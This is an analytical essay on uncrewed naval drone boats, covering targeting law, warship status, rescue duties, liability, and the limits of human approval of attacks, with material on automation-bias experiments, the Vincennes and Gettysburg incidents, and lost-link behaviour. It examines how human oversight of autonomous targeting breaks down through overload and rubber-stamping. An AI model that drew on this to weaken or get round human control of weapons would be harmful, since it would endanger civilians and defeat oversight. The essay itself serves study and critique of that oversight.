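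Small coastal fishing boats and hospital ships have special protection. If there is doubt whether such a vessel is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it isn't. They may attack a fishing boat that ignores an order to move only if they can show that they could not divert, capture or otherwise control it, that its behaviour was grave enough to make it a military objective or to justify assuming it was one, and that the civilian harm would not be disproportionate. The same conditions apply to a hospital ship, which must also receive a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. A hospital ship's painted markings may not show in an infrared image, so if a vessel is labelled "large passenger vessel" at night, the operator should check the official list of hospital ships.

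These protections depend on combatants not abusing them. The San Remo Manual classes an attack by people pretending to be civilians as perfidy, a forbidden betrayal of the trust that legal protection creates. Attacking with an explosive boat disguised as a fishing boat, with dummies as crew, would be a clear example.

### The tanker *Blue*

On the morning of 8 July 2026, a Sea Baby maritime drone hit the stern of the tanker *Blue* near Russian-occupied Yalta, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) gives its reasons in *SSU's Sea Baby maritime drone hits russian shadow fleet tanker Blue*. The SBU describes the *Blue* as part of the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of international sanctions, and notes that the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and Ukraine have sanctioned it. Russia uses the oil profits to finance the war, so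 the SBU argues that each strike reduces Russia's revenue and makes its military logistics more expensive. It concludes that such ships are "legitimate military targets".

The announcement does not claim that the *Blue* was fuelling Russian forces, carrying troops or refusing an order to stop. It does say that "the enemy ship" tried to engage the drone, which could mean the tanker. But the Security Service of Ukraine's *Long-range sanctions in action* attributes the attempt to the Russian air force, as does Babel. The difference matters legally because a merchant ship that sails under the protection of military aircraft may become a military objective, but a ship does not become one just because aircraft respond to an attack on it.

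In *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Heintschel von Heinegg analyses two earlier Sea Baby strikes, on the tankers *Kairos* and *Virat*. He thinks there were good reasons to assume that the Russian government employed or chartered both ships, which would make them enemy vessels despite their Gambian flags. Ukraine could then have captured them. It could also have destroyed them under the law of capture, but only after moving the crews and the ships' papers to safety, which apparently nobody tried to do. The strikes were therefore lawful only if the tankers were military objectives. The same reasoning would apply to the *Blue* if the Russian government controlled it, though the SBU's announcement gives no details of its ownership or charter.

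The case for treating such a tanker as a military objective rests on a broad American reading of "military action". The United States has long argued that objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight are lawful targets, and oil exports can pay for missiles. RSIS, a Singaporean research school, has published the view that most countries accept wartime attacks on merchant ships that support the enemy's war economy. Heintschel von Heinegg adds that few governments protested against the Ukrainian strikes, which he takes as a sign that states may be coming to accept the American position.

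The experts writing for Just Security reject that position. They argue that money from ordinary exports is too remote from military action to meet the definition. The law of naval warfare also already lets navies stop enemy trade by searching ships, seizing them or declaring a blockade. If revenue alone made a tanker a target, a navy could skip these steps, which exist partly to keep crews alive.

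This seems the better reading of the two-part test. Almost any profitable export helps a government pay for a war, so the argument could also justify attacks on the ships that carry Ukraine's grain. Other governments' silence is ambiguous, because they may sympathise with Ukraine without believing that the law allows such attacks in general. Heintschel von Heinegg himself accepts that the question isn't settled. The lawfulness of the strike on the *Blue* therefore depends, on the published facts, on a disputed theory. Evidence that the tanker was supplying the Russian fleet would make the case that the strike was lawful much stronger.

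Sanctions on a ship don't establish that it may lawfully be attacked, because the decision to impose them doesn't apply the two-part test. They restrict trade, insurance and access to ports, though a sanctions file may contain useful evidence about the ship's owner and cargo. Daily Sabah's *Ukraine targets Black Sea 'shadow fleet' tanker with naval drones* reports that Vladimir Putin called earlier strikes piracy, but this doesn't settle whether they were lawful, since piracy in law covers acts for private ends.

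Even under the American theory, the SBU would have had to consider precautions and proportionality, including the risk of an oil spill and, in the ICRC's view, the danger to the crew. Its announcement mentions neither. A boat's software might confirm that the ship ahead is the *Blue*, but its legal status depends on a charter, a cargo and a disputed legal theory. People have to resolve those matters before the boat leaves and check during the approach that nothing important has changed.

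### Whether an empty boat can be a warship

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that bears the external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The dispute over whether autonomous vessels can be warships is mainly about the crew requirement. Their status matters because only warships have the full rights of a belligerent ship, including the right to stop and search other ships.

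Under the US Navy's handbook and the Newport Manual, a warship's commander and crew need not be on board. Heintschel von Heinegg defends this view in the Lieber Institute's tribute to Dinstein. States banned privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, in 1856, and he argues that later definitions of a warship were meant to ensure that only disciplined forces under state control used such powers. On this reading, naval personnel controlling the vessel from shore satisfy the rule's purpose.

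*From technology to law* checks a sea drone against each part of Article 29 and reaches the opposite conclusion. It accepts that an uncrewed craft can be a ship, carry a flag and have a remote commander, but argues that "manned" requires a crew physically aboard. If software makes every decision, the craft also fails the command requirement, because a state can't commission a program as an officer. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese research group SCSPI, criticises the American handbook for trying to change the definition unilaterally. The experts revising the San Remo Manual were also divided.

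The physical-crew reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "manned", while the American reading better explains why the requirement exists. There is too little state practice to choose between them. Australia uses the broader term "naval vessels", and Ukraine generally calls its boats drones or weapons. The Newport Manual classes as weapons those remotely controlled explosive boats that destroy themselves, so the Corsairs that struck Bandar Abbas would probably not be warships under either reading. A larger, reusable vessel such as Seahawk might be a warship under the American one.

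If an uncrewed vessel is a weapon, a state's forces may use it against a military objective as they would a torpedo, subject to the ordinary rules on attacks. Heintschel von Heinegg warns that denying uncrewed vessels warship status would bar them from carrying out attacks, but that follows only if the vessel needs its own legal right to attack. The lack of warship status therefore doesn't by itself make a strike unlawful, and the target must be lawful whatever the vessel's status.

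The Article 29 dispute matters much more for visit and search. A warship with reasonable grounds for suspicion orders a merchant ship to stop and sends a party aboard to inspect its papers and cargo. If a search at sea is unsafe, the warship can divert the ship to a port. If the search confirms the suspicion, the warship can capture the ship, and a prize court, a national court for captured ships, decides what happens to the ship and cargo. An uncrewed boat has no boarding party, but a crewed warship nearby could send one and use the boat to watch and hail the merchant ship, which largely avoids the dispute.

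If the boat acts alone, even ordering a ship to stop is difficult, because the captain may reasonably doubt that a voice from an empty speedboat has legal authority. Under a 1936 agreement, still in force for 51 states, a warship may sink a merchant ship without first bringing the people aboard to safety only if the merchant ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Traditionally, the warship would first fire a blank charge and then shots across the bow. Under New Zealand's manual, changing course to escape isn't clear resistance. Software might detect that a tanker is still doing 12 knots five minutes after the order, but a laden tanker can need much longer than that to stop, and its crew may not have understood the call.

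The dispute about force against merchant ships extends beyond uncrewed boats. ThePrint reports that the United States defended its 2026 strikes on commercial tankers during the Iran blockade as lawful maritime enforcement, while critics saw them as a threat to the protection of civilian shipping. Such a defence depends heavily on what each ship did after the warnings, so a navy that relies on it needs recordings of the warnings and the replies.

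### Rescue after an attack

The Second Geneva Convention requires parties to a conflict to take all possible measures, without delay after each engagement, to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. They must also protect and care for these people and search for the dead. The duty covers enemies as well as a state's own forces. Additional Protocol I extends the Convention's protection to civilians in the same situation. An order that there shall be no survivors is always unlawful.

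The duty to rescue survivors extends only to what is possible given the danger, the distance and the limits of the equipment. An explosive boat that has just destroyed itself can't rescue anyone, but the duty falls on the state, which may have other boats or aircraft nearby. The state can also pass the position to a coastguard or ask merchant ships to help. Planners who send uncrewed boats far from any rescuer should decide before the attack what they will do about survivors.

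The Corsair's rescue off Oman in June 2026 shows that an uncrewed boat can do part of this work. Small Wars Journal's *Meet the Drone Boat That Just Made Military History* (2026) summarises a report that the boat located and recovered both aviators from a US Army Apache helicopter. Officials said a person was steering the boat remotely. The rescue was the American military's first publicised use of an uncrewed boat to recover aircrew in war. The cause of the crash was still under investigation, though President Trump said Iran had shot the helicopter down.

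The case is weak evidence that uncrewed boats could rescue survivors of their own attacks. The Corsair collected two trained Americans whose side wanted them back and had a boat available. It didn't have to find enemy sailors among burning wreckage, or lift people too badly hurt to climb aboard. Its payload is usually given as 1,000 pounds, roughly the weight of five or six adults, whereas the Omani navy had to rescue 24 Indian crew members from a single tanker after an American missile hit it, according to a headline in ThePrint. A small uncrewed boat might still drop life rafts, mark the position and keep a camera on survivors until a larger vessel arrived. Once a navy has shown that it can help survivors in these ways, it will find it harder to argue that no rescue was possible.

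### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Suppose a USV's software misidentifies a fishing boat as a fast patrol boat, an operator approves the attack and four fishermen die. International law can hold the state, the commander and the operator to different standards, while a developer's liability depends largely on national law. None of them can transfer responsibility to the program, which can't be punished or pay compensation.

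The attacking state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and owes compensation if they broke the law of war. The fishermen's government has to show a breach, but it doesn't have to prove which officer was at fault. If the attackers took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the boat was military, the attack may have been a lawful error. If they ignored a second camera that showed nets on the deck, the case for a breach is much stronger. The state also has a duty to review new weapons before using them.

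A commander is responsible for unlawful orders and can also be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule is harder to apply when a classifier misidentifies a vessel, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and an operator who honestly believed the target was a patrol boat may not have committed one. A commander who used the software despite test results showing that it often labelled fishing boats as military could still face discipline or a negligence charge under national law.

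The duty to take precautions also applies to the operator, who is among those who "execute" an attack. An order is no defence if the operator knows that it is unlawful or if it is obviously unlawful. War crimes for attacking civilians generally require intent, though courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough. Approving a target after seeing children aboard would be strong evidence of intent. If the operator approved a red symbol within eight seconds, on a display that showed no picture and that the navy had trained operators to trust, that would suggest that responsibility lies more with those who designed and ran the system.

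**The developer** can be criminally liable for knowingly helping someone commit a war crime, but selling a poor classifier in good faith does not count as knowing help. Victims or the navy might sue for negligence or breach of contract, depending on national law. American courts can shield a military contractor that followed precise specifications approved by the government, if it warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A developer who hid poor results for small boats would therefore be in a much worse legal position than one who reported them and was overruled.

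Proving whether an attack was lawful depends on records that the public rarely sees. Investigators would need the original images, the software version, the label and score it produced, the display as the operator saw it, the radio calls, the orders and the earlier test results. If the images were stored only aboard an explosive boat, the attack will have destroyed them. A neural network's internal calculations may not explain why it produced the wrong label, but a saved test report can show whether people had reason to expect that mistake.

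## What the person approving an attack can check

Human approval of an attack, which navies often cite in response to doubts about targeting software, is reassuring only if the person approving it can check something. An officer can exercise judgement with a clear picture of a patrol boat, knowledge of whose it is and ten minutes to decide, but not when approving an attack on the fourth red symbol in a minute. The log may record "approved by operator" in both cases.

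### Three forms of control

The most direct form of control is to require a person to approve each attack before the weapon fires. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". A person "on the loop" instead supervises a system that attacks unless someone stops it. Or a person may set limits in advance, such as an area, a period and a kind of target, and the weapon then attacks whatever fits them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that people who activate such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

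The table lists what each form of control requires before it counts as a judgement.

| | The person must see | The person must understand | The person must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | The latest picture and its age, the track, nearby vessels, any evidence against the label | How often the software mislabels such vessels in these conditions; why this one would be a lawful target | Refuse, wait, send the boat closer, correct the label |
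| Supervising with power to stop | Each planned attack before it happens, the seconds left, the state of the link | What the system does if nobody acts; how long a stop order takes to work | Stop one attack or all of them |
| Setting limits in advance | Recent traffic in the area and who is likely to enter it | Which harmless vessels also fit the target description | Change the area, period, description and number of attacks; recall the boat |

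The power to stop an attack is of little use if the warning is too short for the supervisor to check the target. Suppose the software announces an attack 30 seconds ahead. The supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice the message and 25 to compare the picture with the label, and the stop order takes 2 seconds to reach the boat. These steps take 37 seconds in total, so the supervisor can stop the attack only by giving the order before finishing the comparison.

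The effect of limits set in advance depends on which vessels later enter the area. If 12 vessels an hour cross the area and the boat searches it for six hours, it will meet 72 vessels that nobody had seen when the commander set the limits. If all 72 are harmless and the software wrongly matches 3% of harmless vessels to the target description, it will mark about two of them for attack. A smaller area or a shorter search would reduce that number, so setting these limits is a form of control even when no one can intervene afterwards.

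Warships have carried weapons with such settings for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an American policy group, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage targets without a person triggering every shot. Their record is weak evidence for letting software attack boats, because many civilian boats approach harbours at 25 knots, while few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the height and speed of an anti-ship missile.

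### How many boats one person can watch

Suppose an operator needs 4 minutes to review one alert: to open the picture, replay the track, compare it with AIS and decide whether to look closer. Reviewing 12 alerts an hour would then take 48 minutes, and reviewing 20 would take 80.

If each boat raises four alerts an hour, three boats produce the 12 alerts and five boats produce the 20. The table assumes that alerts arrive at random moments and that one operator takes them in order. A standard formula from queueing theory then gives the average wait as the fraction of the hour the operator is busy, multiplied by the review time and divided by twice the fraction the operator is free. For three boats, this is 0.8 × 4 ÷ (2 × 0.2), or 8 minutes.

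| Boats | Alerts an hour | Minutes of work an hour | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.7 minutes |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 2.3 minutes |
| 3 | 12 | 48 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | Keeps growing: one alert left over each hour |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | Keeps growing: five alerts left over each hour |

Even when an operator has 12 spare minutes an hour, an alert can wait 8 minutes. In that time a boat at 14 knots covers nearly two nautical miles and a boat at 35 knots covers 4.7. With five boats, 15 alerts will be waiting after three hours, and a new one will wait an hour for its turn. The boat that was half an hour from the anchored tanker would reach it well before then.

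Real alerts also tend to come in bursts. When a fishing fleet leaves harbour at dawn, several USVs may flag it at once, and two of them may send separate alerts about the same boat.

When an hour's alerts take more than an hour to check, the operator can spend less time on each one, but 20 alerts leave only three minutes each, with no breaks. The software can hide the lowest-ranked alerts, including any attacker that it has ranked too low. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but more attackers will then get through. The navy can add operators, but this reduces the saving that made a fleet of small boats attractive. Under pressure, people are likely to look less carefully, because that needs no permission.

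Where real threats are rare, most alerts will also be false, and operators will learn to dismiss them. The Military Times opinion piece *The military’s fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with unexplained error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. An operator who has learnt to clear alerts without looking could dismiss a real attacker or approve an attack on a harmless target.

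### Experiments on trusting advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving due weight to contrary evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape, and had five practice rounds. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most of their answers, they received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they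 could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Their results fit this explanation, but the rates measure how often people changed their answers, and changing a wrong answer after correct advice is not a mistake.

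*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that distinguishes good AI advice from bad. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

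Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the participants' distrust. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, would produce 519 trials before any exclusions, almost the same as the 516 they counted. The 45% therefore seems to include trials in which participants already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

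The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't prove that training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, did better than the public in the practice rounds, and took the survey three years later. The experiment also did not test experienced officers at the end of a night watch. It could not test what happens when software gives no warning, which matters a great deal on a USV whose operator sees only what the software flags.

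Every participant also had to answer before receiving advice, whereas an operator usually sees the label first and may then interpret a blurred picture to fit it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more such errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen many correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely.

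### How two services used similar machines

Organisations can make automation bias more or less likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. With either system, the crew can identify each track by hand, have the software identify threats for a person to engage, or let the software fire by itself while a person can halt it.

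The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the crews' training relied on rote drills. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. According to Breaking Defense, the batteries made only 11 launches in total. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

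On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might fail, but it also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came back. So even a crew that distrusts its equipment may follow a rule that treats the lack of a correct reply as evidence of a threat.

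The comparison shows that "a person must confirm" describes very different practices. It can't show which policy is safer, because it covers only two services and a handful of accidents, and particularly because the services faced different threats. The Navy's worst case happened aboard one of the first ships to carry Aegis, before that manual.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The main official source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), which includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

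The investigation found that Aegis performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Kahn and colleagues write in the CSET study that the system identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew disregarded this. But according to Crowe's review, Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type and left that decision to people. The case is therefore poor evidence that the crew rejected correct advice from a machine.

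The crew was misled by a different piece of equipment, the ship's "identification friend or foe" system, which sends a radio query and reads the coded reply. An operator picked up a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had first aimed the query at the Bandar Abbas area, and the system did not automatically follow the aircraft as it moved away. Atmospheric conditions that day may have carried in a reply from another aircraft. The reply may well have been genuine, but the crew attached it to the wrong track.

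The main screens did not help the captain notice a mistake. Crowe recommended studying a way to show directly whether a contact was climbing or descending, and separating vital information from the rest. He also thought the captain and his main assistants should not have to look back and forth between displays.

Gaps in procedure made the crew's errors harder to catch. The ship had no formal process for designating targets amid civilian air traffic, and the investigation recommended strengthening the role of the officer in charge of air defence. Crowe wanted senior watch officers to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the tactical picture just before the captain fired. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the combat centre disputed the F-14 label.

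The most puzzling human error concerned altitude. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A sailor then reported that it was descending, when it was climbing and above 13,000 feet. Three others supported him, though the investigation couldn't establish that they had reached this view independently. The captain decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report.

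Crowe judged that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew and that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He was reviewing his own service's conduct, and his view that the errors made little difference is open to argument. But he also pointed out that without the F-14 report, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it in much the same way. An "unknown" label from a classifier likewise gives a vessel no protection if the rules treat unknown vessels as enemies.

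### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea as they returned to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* from a mission against the Houthis. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser mistook one of the jets for an incoming missile. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), one missile destroyed a jet and another narrowly missed a second, but nobody died or suffered a major injury.

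The Navy released its findings a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the 152-page investigation as describing a rapid series of missteps that night, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's own summary, quoted by SeaWaves, cites a lack of integrated training, in which the units of a group practise together. Mistaking a returning jet for a missile was a human error, made more likely by both a technical problem, the failed equipment, and an organisational one, the rushed training. Sensor faults are much harder to distinguish from display faults in the public accounts than they were in the *Vincennes* case.

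The crew had been under continuous threat from missiles and drones, but officials repeatedly said that the incident was preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The carrier had launched these aircraft, so the information that would have saved them existed within the same group of ships. No one in the operations room has comparable information about a fishing crew near a USV.

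Neither cruiser used a modern AI classifier, and neither case involved an uncrewed vessel, so the two cases provide no error rate for today's software. Both crews also believed their own lives were in danger, whereas a USV has no crew on board, although the crew of a ship it protects may be at risk.

Errors could easily pass between USV operators who share one labelled display, as they did among the crew of *Vincennes*. There, a label spread without a fresh check, people confirmed one another's mistakes, and the captain relied on reports because he couldn't examine every sensor himself. The time pressure may also be similar. The captain had less than five minutes from learning of the threat. A 35-knot boat that a low camera first picks out at three nautical miles will reach the USV in just over five minutes.

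### Whether a human in the loop makes the system safe

The argument for relying on human approval is that the software may make mistakes, but a person will catch them before anyone dies. It depends on several premises:

- *The person has evidence that the software did not supply.* This fails if the operator sees only a label, or the same ten-pixel picture that the software misread.
- *There is time to use it.* A commander can review a fixed pier for months. The queue with five boats leaves no such time.
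- *The person can recognise the error.* This is plausible when nets are visible on deck, but a picture can't show that a tanker's charter ended last week.
- *The person will act on a doubt.* The West Point results suggest that people usually resist wrong advice if they have formed their own view first. Fatigue, habit and a superior who expects quick approvals all weaken this.
- *A refusal takes effect.* The boat must receive it in time, and silence must mean that it doesn't attack.

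If each of these five conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The real figures are unknown, and the failures would often occur together, since a rushed operator is short of both time and evidence. But the calculation shows how a safeguard can be weak overall even when each part seems reliable.

Defenders of the software rightly point out that people misidentify ships without AI. Tired lookouts miss boats, and the crew of *Vincennes* had accurate data but wrongly reported that an aircraft was diving. A simple program that displayed "climbing" beside the contact might have corrected them. An experiment by Horowitz and Kahn also provides some support. Some participants had done badly in practice and gave a wrong first answer before the algorithm offered a correction. Among these participants, accuracy rose with knowledge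 of AI, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

This reply shows that removing the software would not by itself make the decision safe, but it doesn't show that a particular classifier helps. To show that, a navy would have to compare crews working alone, the software alone and crews using the software, on the same vessels and after the same number of hours awake. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that tools which reduce mental effort can make people more likely to leave their judgement to the machine. As the software improves, it should help more with ordinary contacts, but its operators will get less practice at catching its rare mistakes.

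### "Control", "judgment" and the UN talks

Governments disagree about what to require of the person in charge. Campaigners and many states use the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of Pentagon Directive 3000.09.

"Control" suggests that someone can influence the weapon while it is operating. A commander can exercise "judgment" entirely beforehand, by choosing the weapon, the area and the target description, and "appropriate" allows the requirement to vary with the weapon and the situation. An explosive boat that searches a small, empty stretch of sea for one class of warship might meet the American standard even if nobody could recall it. Some supporters of meaningful control would accept tight limits on where and when the boat operates as control, while others would insist that someone be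 able to stop it.

The American phrase is more flexible, which makes it easier to apply to missile defence but harder for an outsider to test. "Meaningful" is also vague. Either phrase would be more useful if it came with the details in the first table. An operator approving 40 alerts an hour is exercising neither control nor judgement in any ordinary sense of the words.

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the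 plan, and the convention decides by consensus. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. Ukraine, whose sea drones feature often in this debate, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

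Under the conference's compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had voted in a UN committee a month earlier for negotiating an instrument.

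For now, the existing law of war applies, but there is no specific treaty rule on how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. The experts' draft text of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, included a call for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which is the problem that the experiments measure. A navy can begin taking such measures before 2028.

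### Displays and procedures that help

A display can show uncertainty in a form the operator can use. "Patrol boat, 0.71" is less helpful than "patrol boat or fishing boat; bow-on, ten pixels wide; the software often confuses these at this range". The display should give evidence against the label, such as "nets visible" or "no weapon seen", as much space as evidence for it. Long explanations may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, while designs that made people check for themselves worked best.

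The display should also show the software's actual test results, because a description such as "extensively tested" can increase an officer's trust even when the software is no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. They present this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would often be sensible. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

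For confirmation to be independent, a second person should see the original picture before seeing the label or hearing anyone else's opinion, since the agreement of four people on *Vincennes* proved to be very weak evidence. Checking with a nearby ship would add evidence as well as another opinion. If the second person disagrees, the rules should require another look rather than let the senior officer simply overrule them.

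An enforced pause disables the approve button until the operator has had time to examine the evidence. It should apply only to attacks, because adding one minute to every alert in the three-boat example would raise the operator's work from 48 minutes to 60 and leave no slack. The system must never delay an order to stop. Commanders also need to decide beforehand when an imminent threat to a crewed ship justifies skipping the pause, because an exception made during an attack is likely to become normal procedure soon afterward.

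Before approving an attack, the operator should record a one-sentence reason, such as "gun visible on foredeck, hull number matches, no reply to three calls". A menu with "target confirmed" already selected would let operators complete the record without thinking. The system should save the reason with the picture as it appeared on the screen, and do the same for refusals, so that supervisors can check how often approvals and refusals were right.

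When an operator approves 200 recommendations in a row, even good records can leave it unclear whether the software was right every time or the operator stopped checking. Supervisors can test this in exercises by planting wrong labels among the real ones and counting how many the operator rejects. An operator who accepts 18 of 20 planted errors isn't an effective safeguard, and the first remedy to try is assigning each operator fewer boats.

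## When the vessel loses contact or control

An operator who refuses an attack, or notices a mistake after approving one, still has to get the message to the boat. Radio contact with small vessels fails often enough that each needs a lost-link behaviour, the program it follows when it loses contact with its operators.

### Why links fail at sea

The radio signals that carry live video travel in roughly straight lines, so the curve of the earth blocks them. Their range in nautical miles is roughly 2.2 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. A boat with an antenna 3 metres above the water can reach a 30-metre mast at about 16 nautical miles. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could relay the signal over about 125 nautical miles, and beyond that operators usually need satellites.

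An enemy can also jam the link. If the jammer is aboard the ship the boat is approaching, the jamming signal's power at the boat's antenna quadruples each time the distance halves. The link is therefore likely to be worst in the last few miles, where a final check matters most.

Satellite links can fail without enemy interference. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, stopped a US Navy test off California and left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift for almost an hour, according to *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). Internal Navy documents also record intermittent Starlink failures, with no clear cause, during tests in the weeks before the outage. In an April 2025 test, Starlink struggled when operators ran several boats and flying drones at once. The Navy's safety report also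 identified problems with the Silvus radios and a Viasat network system, so adding other suppliers' equipment had not solved the problem.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Jeans that Starlink's wide coverage outweighs the risk of an outage. That is reasonable for a surveillance boat, which can wait an hour for the connection to return. For a boat on its way to attack a ship, whether the risk is acceptable depends on what the boat does while it is disconnected.

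Damage can also cut a link. A wave or a bullet may break one boat's antenna, and a hit on the controlling ship may cut off all its boats at once. If a link fails only partly, an operator may still be able to command a boat after the video freezes, because a stop order needs far less bandwidth than live video.

Engineers have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. A 10-second limit would trigger the lost-link behaviour during many harmless gaps in contact. With a 60-second limit, a boat at 35 knots travels nearly 0.6 nautical miles before the behaviour begins.

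### What the boat can do without its operators

| Behaviour | Risk to civilians | Risk to the mission | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine | Ships may run into it; it drifts, perhaps with explosives aboard | The mission halts until the link returns | High, because anyone can tow it away |
| Hold position | It may obstruct a traffic lane, though it can still give way | It burns fuel and achieves little | High near an enemy coast |
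| Return | Small, if it avoids traffic well | It gives up the task and may lead an enemy to its base | Lower, unless it runs out of fuel |
| Continue without weapons | Small, for the same reason | It can still gather information but can't attack | Grows as it nears the enemy |
| Continue an approved attack | Greatest when the target is a moving ship | Smallest | Low if it explodes, high if it misses |
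| Disable itself | It may leave a wreck, leaking fuel or live explosives | A brief outage can cost the whole boat | Lowest, if it destroys its equipment and data |

Stopping seems to have done no harm off California, but a stopped boat in a two-knot current drifts 12 nautical miles in six hours, which could take it into a shipping lane or a hostile harbour. Holding position and returning both depend on accurate position data. If the enemy is also spoofing satellite navigation, the boat may hold the wrong position or head for the wrong coast.

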